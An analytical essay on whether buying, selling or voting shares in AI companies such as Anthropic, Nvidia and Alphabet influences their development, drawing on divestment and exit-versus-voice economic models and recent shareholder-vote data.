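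Extra buyers can also make pay in shares more attractive, but only at a private company whose staff would otherwise struggle to sell. The higher price itself benefits employees who received shares earlier, but is of little use to those about to receive new ones. *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* points out that companies often set executives' share grants in dollars. An executive due $1 million of shares gets fewer of them when the price is high, and gains only if the price rises afterwards. If purchases have already pushed the price up and so lowered future returns, the grant is worth slightly less over time.

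### What avoiding the shares costs an investor

A small effect on the company could still be worth having if it costs the investor even less. In *Analyzing divestment*, which covers harmful companies in general, Christiano (2019) argued that the first dollar of divestment is almost free, and that an investor could give up less than $1 to cut a harmful company's output by more than $5.

This is compatible with an effect of only a cent or two per dollar sold, because the investor sacrifices only what they lose by holding a slightly worse portfolio, not the whole amount sold. Suppose an investor with $1 million would ideally keep 5% of it in Anthropic, the risk specific to Anthropic's shares is 30% a year, and the investor is about as cautious as standard models assume. Selling $10,000 of the shares then costs the investor the equivalent of about $9 a year. At 1.4 cents per dollar, it also reduces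 what Anthropic raises by about $140, or 15 times the cost. Selling all $50,000 costs about $225 a year and reduces the money raised by about $700, only 3 times the cost. The ratio falls because the reduction is proportional to the amount sold, while the cost grows with the square of that amount.

Hauke Hillebrandt, who had co-written a report on impact investing, replied that the argument puts too much weight on the first dollar. He said that costs rise after that, that divestment funds are expensive to set up, and that Christiano had acknowledged they would appeal to few people. Hillebrandt also doubted the 5-to-1 ratio because, if it were right, companies could cheaply ruin competitors by betting against their shares.

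To test the argument at scale, he assumed a ratio of 10 to 1 for fossil fuels. Eliminating the industry's $10 trillion of yearly revenue would then cost investors $1 trillion, which he thought could do more good if spent on clean energy research. He put the cost at $285 per ton of carbon dioxide, though he said he wasn't sure of the calculation. That figure is actually the industry's revenue per ton. Dividing it by 10 gives a cost of about $29, which is much less discouraging. His objection about scale is stronger, because the ratio falls as investors sell more, so the return on the first dollar can't be applied to a whole industry.

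By the same reasoning, an investor who already holds a sensible amount of AI shares gains almost nothing from buying another $10,000 worth, unless they know something the market doesn't.

### Investing and donating the gains

Some people accept that buying AI shares does a little harm but expect to do more good by donating the profits. In a reply to ashl, an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared a $5 billion investment in Nvidia with a $50 million donation to METR.

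The employee supposed that half of the investment would go straight into building AI infrastructure, adding $2.5 billion. A pause in AI development might reduce Nvidia's spending on the build-out by $1 trillion. If METR had a 2.5% chance of contributing substantially to a pause, and its contribution were 10%, its work would reduce expected spending by 2.5% × 10% × $1 trillion, or $2.5 billion. Donating another $50 million to METR might double that reduction. If so, the donation would cancel the harm from the whole investment, and to fund it the investor would need to earn only 1% more from Nvidia than elsewhere. Nvidia had beaten the US stock market by about 500% over five years.

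The estimate of harm is far too high for shares bought on an exchange. Even at Anthropic's rate of 1.4 cents per dollar invested, a $5 billion purchase would add $70 million to AI spending, not $2.5 billion. Nvidia's rate should be lower still because it has been buying back shares. If each donated dollar prevented just one dollar of AI spending, the investor could still cancel the harm by donating 1.4% of the amount invested.

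The weaker assumption is that the investor will have extra profits to donate. Past returns don't show that Nvidia will beat other stocks in future, since its price already reflects what investors expect of AI. Someone who earns the same return from other shares can donate just as much without buying Nvidia. The case for buying Nvidia is stronger if money for AI safety does more good when AI advances quickly, because AI shares would probably return the most then.

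ashl objected that the probabilities for METR were doing most of the work, and that AI companies can also get leverage from their money, for example by lobbying against a pause. If every dollar of lobbying led to $20 of extra AI infrastructure, and Nvidia spent the whole $70 million on lobbying, the harm would be $1.4 billion. At the METR employee's ratio of 50 to 1, a donation of $28 million would still offset it. The employee conceded that there was no specific evidence for METR's figures, but answered that the best of several safety groups would need to achieve less than 1% of the claimed effect.

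It may also be hard to find a good use for the money. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, turned down a chance to invest early in Anthropic. He said he did not regret missing a 350-fold gain, partly because he knew of few places to donate that he was confident wouldn't do more harm than good.

### Buying new shares from the company

When an investor buys shares in a primary round, the whole dollar goes to the company, compared with a few cents at most for an ordinary purchase on the exchange. The effect of the investment then depends on whether someone else would have supplied the money. Jaan Tallinn has defended his early investment in Anthropic by arguing that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising funds. He said venture capital firms would have provided as much without him, perhaps at a better valuation for the company.

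Tallinn has a stake in that conclusion, but it is plausible. Venture capital firms have backed several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff from the start. One critic first argued that Anthropic would have struggled to start without backers like Tallinn, but later accepted that it could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars without them. But the early backers may also have helped in ways that other investors might not have. Tallinn thought it plausible that having investors known for their concern about AI helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, and Dai declined to invest partly because he did not want to signal approval of its plans.

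Other investors would clearly have replaced a small buyer in Anthropic's IPO. The shares opened about a third above the $83 offer price, so many people wanted more shares at that price than they got. An extra order mostly took shares from another bidder and didn't change how much Anthropic raised, unless it was large enough to affect the offer price. It is less clear that other investors would have replaced a buyer in OpenAI's November round. OpenAI had to accept a lower valuation than it wanted, which suggests that too few investors were willing to buy at its asking price. A large new investor could have increased the amount OpenAI raised or reduced the number of shares it had to give up.

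## Whether owning shares gives influence over AI companies

Berk and van Binsbergen found almost no price effect from divestment and advised socially conscious investors to hold shares in harmful companies and use their votes to change those companies. *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) works out when voting does better than selling.

### Why a small shareholder votes for the safer choice

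In Broccardo and colleagues' model, each company either stays harmful or pays a fixed cost to become clean. The weight investors give to other people's welfare can range from zero to the weight they give their own.

Suppose a company has 1,000 equal shareholders and could adopt a safer technology that costs it $10 million and spares the public $50 million of harm. Each shareholder would lose $10,000. Other people would gain $40.01 million overall, because the public gains $50 million and the other 999 shareholders lose $9.99 million. A shareholder therefore votes for the safer technology if she values a dollar to someone else at more than 0.025 cents. A sole owner would bear the whole $10 million, so she would choose it only if she valued a dollar to someone else at more than 20 cents.

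As ownership spreads, the weight a shareholder must put on harm to others before voting for the safer technology shrinks towards zero. Any shareholder who cares at all about that harm then votes for the safer technology whenever it prevents more harm than it costs. If the majority votes yes, every shareholder pays, as with a tax, so nobody can leave the cost to others.

Large shareholders have worse incentives. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont could have spent $19 million on incinerating a toxic substance that went on to do an estimated $350 million of harm. One family owned about 20% of DuPont and would have lost $3.8 million. Someone with $500,000 spread across the whole stock market would have lost 19 cents. (Broccardo and colleagues had no evidence that the family took part in the decision.)

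The model assumes that people vote as if their own vote decided the outcome, and that they consider the cost to other shareholders. If voters consider only the harm, they will support reforms that cost more than they are worth.

### Why selling does less

Managers in the model want the highest share price, so a company becomes clean only if its shares will then be worth at least as much as before. As in Heinkel and colleagues' model, investors who care less buy what divestors sell, which undoes part of the effect. If a fraction μ of investors hold only clean companies, the result is

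clean companies = μN − μ(1 − μ)k

where N is the number of companies and k is the clean-up cost divided by the price fall needed for the market to absorb one more company's shares.

With 100 companies and a k of 50, divestment by 10% of investors converts 5.5 companies, and divestment by half converts 37.5. If other investors buy more readily, so that k is 200, no companies convert until more than half of investors have divested. In most models, divestment has small effects on the share prices of listed companies, which suggests that k is high.

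Divestors also give up returns, because clean companies earn less but cost the same to buy. Even in the most favorable case, when nearly everyone else has divested too, an investor gives up about three-quarters of the clean-up cost for each company converted. In the example where clean-up costs $10 million and the harm is $50 million, she would divest only if she valued a dollar of benefit to others at 15 cents or more, 600 times the weight that was enough for her to vote yes.

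Voice achieves the best outcome for society if most investors care even slightly about others, while exit does so only if everybody cares significantly. If most investors are selfish, they vote against worthwhile reforms, and exit does at least as well as voice, though it always falls short of the best outcome.

Divestment can also make society worse off. Suppose a clean-up costs $10 million but prevents only $9 million of harm. An investor who values a dollar to others at 90 cents counts that as a benefit of $8.1 million. If nearly everyone else has divested, staying divested may cost her only $7.5 million for each company that cleans up as a result, so she stays out and the company spends more on the clean-up than the harm it prevents. Shareholders voting as the model assumes would have rejected the clean-up.

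Broccardo and colleagues acknowledged that exit is better at changing minds, because each well-known person or institution that sells gives the press a new story. An investor concerned about safety who sells publicly might have more effect through the announcement than through the trade.

### Who controls the votes

The result for voice depends on shareholders having votes that bind the company, and shareholders of the main AI companies mostly don't have them. Broccardo and colleagues note that founders who foresee pressure from shareholders can give themselves extra votes before they sell any shares.

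Before its IPO, Anthropic adopted a share structure that prevents public shareholders from holding a majority of the votes on almost all matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes of shares. The public can buy only Class A shares, which have one vote each but never more than 49.9% of the total vote. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries the other 50.1% on almost all matters. Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees, elect a majority of the board. Amazon and Google hold mostly non-voting shares.

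Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A holders will generally not affect any outcome, "regardless of how they vote." The exception is when most of the founders can't agree. The Class F share then follows the split among Class A votes, so outside shareholders could change the result. The founders' arrangement ends once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Mowshowitz read the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, and thought the trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

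OpenAI's outside shareholders don't choose its board. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint the directors.

At Alphabet, founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have 52.7% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) put founder control of Meta at 60.8%. In *Exit vs. Voice*, a summary of their paper, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales named Mark Zuckerberg's majority at Facebook as a case where engagement is not feasible.

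Outside shareholders have tried to change this. At Alphabet's meeting in June 2026, a proposal to give every share one vote failed with 3.85 billion votes in favor, or 31.1%. About 8.5 billion votes were cast against it, and holders of the ten-vote shares could have cast 8.36 billion of those. If they did, about 96% of the remaining votes were in favor. A similar proposal at Meta failed with 26.5% in favor.

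Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have one vote per share, so at those companies a majority of ordinary investors could win.

### Votes on AI proposals

Shareholders have voted on several AI-related proposals in the past two years, most of them asking for reports. PRI, a UN-backed investor network, recorded the result for one on the human rights effects of Alphabet's AI-driven advertising. The last column below shows estimated support at Alphabet without the ten-vote shares.

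| Company | Proposal | 2025 | 2026 | 2026, without ten-vote shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of AI training data | 12.3% | 12.2% | 37.6% | *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* |
| Alphabet | Report on AI-generated misinformation | – | 9.3% | 28.6% | *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* |
| Alphabet | Make the audit committee responsible for AI | – | 3.7% | 11.5% | *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* |
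| Alphabet | Report on water use and AI | – | 1.5% | 4.6% | *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* |
| Alphabet | Human rights assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.3% | – | – | PRI |
| Meta | Report on AI data use | 9.9% | 10.2% | – | Glass Lewis |
| Amazon | Report on data centers, AI and climate targets | 20.1% | 18.4% | – | Glass Lewis |
| Amazon | Create a worker-oriented AI advisory council | – | 0.001% | – | Glass Lewis |

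In these proposals, shareholders did not ask any company to slow down its AI development or limit what its models can do. Average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026.

Founder control only partly explains why these proposals failed. Even without the ten-vote shares, no AI proposal at Alphabet would have passed, and Amazon has no such shares. Either most investors didn't care enough or they didn't think these proposals would help. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, favored the second explanation, arguing that investors are reluctant to override a board unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution.

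Support from large institutions wasn't enough to pass a shareholder proposal at Alphabet. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a coalition of more than 40 investors asked the company to report on how governments could misuse its cloud and AI products, and that Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed the request. The coalition managed $1.15 trillion but held only $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, or 0.05% of the company. The proposal got 6% of the vote, or an estimated 18.5% excluding the shares that carry ten votes each.

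Broccardo and colleagues wrote when support for such campaigns was rising. In the first half of 2021, 20% of environmental and social proposals at US companies won a majority, up from 3% in 2016. Support has since fallen. According to *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026), only about 7% of all proposals won a majority in 2026, and no environmental proposal did in 2025 or 2026. Most US shareholder proposals are advisory, so a board can ignore one that passes.

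Shareholders may soon find it harder to get a proposal onto the ballot. In September 2026 the US securities regulator, the SEC, proposed to abolish the rule that makes companies include shareholders' proposals. Without the rule, state law and company bylaws would decide what shareholders can raise. McRitchie (2026), who opposes the change, expected in *Lobby Day* that a final vote on it could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. SEC staff have already stopped ruling on most companies' requests to leave proposals out. In 2025, when staff still ruled, Amazon objected to twelve proposals, and four reached a vote. In 2026 it objected to seven, and none did.

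Investors don't need to buy extra AI shares to take part in these votes. Anyone with an ordinary index fund already owns part of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and some fund managers, including BlackRock, have begun to let clients choose how the fund votes on their behalf. For a small investor, choosing a fund by its voting policy probably gives more influence than buying a few thousand dollars of shares.

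### Disagreement about the harm

The model assumes that everyone knows how much harm a company does and what it would cost to stop. Broccardo and colleagues warned that voice and exit both weaken when companies know more than their investors or when investors have different concerns. The proposals at Alphabet covered water, misinformation and training data, and came from groups as different as a church pension plan and a conservative advocacy group. Even investors who are concerned about safety disagree about whether a leading developer should slow down, since a less careful rival might take its place.

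In the model, a company that becomes clean sells as much as before and its harm disappears. The model leaves out the possibility that a careful AI developer loses customers to a careless one. If that happens, the reform prevents less harm than it seems to. A diversified shareholder could respond by voting for the same limits at every listed company, but those limits wouldn't apply to private or foreign developers.

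The danger from advanced AI could also give selfish investors a reason to vote for caution. An investor who owns shares across the whole market loses money if one company's AI damages all the others. Broccardo and colleagues set this motive aside because they were interested in harm to people who own no shares.

### Whether responsible investors have changed companies

*Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* (Heath, Macciocchi, Michaely and colleagues, 2023) compared the companies that responsible funds hold with other companies. The funds' companies polluted less, had more diverse boards and treated their workers better. But the funds had selected companies that were already better and did not improve them. When a sudden shift of money increased the funds' holdings, the companies whose shares they bought didn't change their behavior significantly.

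This is weaker evidence against voting than it first appears, because the funds in the same study showed little sign of trying to influence companies through shareholder proposals. By contrast, Naaraayanan and colleagues (2021), whose work Broccardo and colleagues cite, found that companies cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after environmental investors targeted them with proposals. Some of those companies may have been about to change anyway, since activists have reason to pick targets that are likely to give way.

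A small shareholder can win a shareholder vote if larger ones agree. *Socially Responsible Divestment* (Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, 2022) gives the example of Engine No. 1, an investment firm that put three climate-friendly directors on the board of the oil company Exxon. Its stake was only $40 million, but the campaign cost $30 million. A group of safety-concerned investors with $1 billion could afford a similar campaign at Microsoft or Amazon, but would need the support of large fund managers. At Anthropic, Alphabet or Meta, the founders could outvote the group even if every other shareholder supported it.

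### Favoring the more careful developer

Edmans and colleagues studied an alternative to blanket divestment, in which an investor buys shares in a harmful company only if it reforms. Suppose a company would do 100 units of harm, and refusing to buy its shares keeps it 5% smaller, which reduces harm to 95. If the investor instead buys the shares in return for a reform that cuts harm per unit of output by 20%, and the investment lets the company grow by 5%, harm falls to 84. But if the reform cuts harm per unit by only 5%, total harm stays at almost 100, and refusing to buy is better.

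Conditional buying therefore suits industries where companies can greatly reduce the harm they do. Edmans and colleagues contrasted fossil fuel companies, which can develop clean energy, with makers of controversial weapons, which can't easily reduce their harm.

An investor's promise to buy shares if a company reforms also has to be credible. After the reform, an investor who cares only about harm would rather not buy, because her money would help the company grow. An investor who also wants profits has a reason to keep the promise, so she may do more good than one who cares only about harm.

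An investor who applied this to AI would announce in advance what she wanted from developers, such as outside testing before each release, then buy shares in those that complied and sell if they stopped. Someone who intends to keep Anthropic shares whatever the company does gives it no incentive to meet such conditions, even if Anthropic is the most careful developer today.

In any case, a threat to sell shares would give Anthropic's founders only a weak incentive to accept a reform. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $29 billion in early December. At a price multiplier of 0.3, even selling $50 billion of Anthropic shares would reduce the value of each founder's holding by only about $200 million, or 0.7%. Founders who cared only about the share price would accept the reform only if it cost less than 0.7% of the company's value.

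Davies and Van Wesep argued in *The Unintended Consequences of Divestment* that divestment may even benefit the executives it targets, because companies often set share grants in dollars, and a lower price means more shares. Suppose divestment keeps the price 5% too low when a company grants an executive $30 million of shares. She gets 5.3% more shares, and if the price has recovered when she sells, she is $1.6 million better off. An executive who has to sell existing shares while the price is low could still lose overall.

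Investors would also have to judge which developer is more careful, mostly from what the companies publish. In Edmans and colleagues' model, the less reliable that information is, the larger the reward has to be and the more attractive blanket exclusion becomes.

The model also includes only one harmful company, so that company's growth always adds to the harm. If a careful AI developer grows by taking customers and staff from a reckless one, buying the careful developer's shares could help even without any reform. But if its growth pushes rivals to move faster, buying its shares could do more harm than the model implies.
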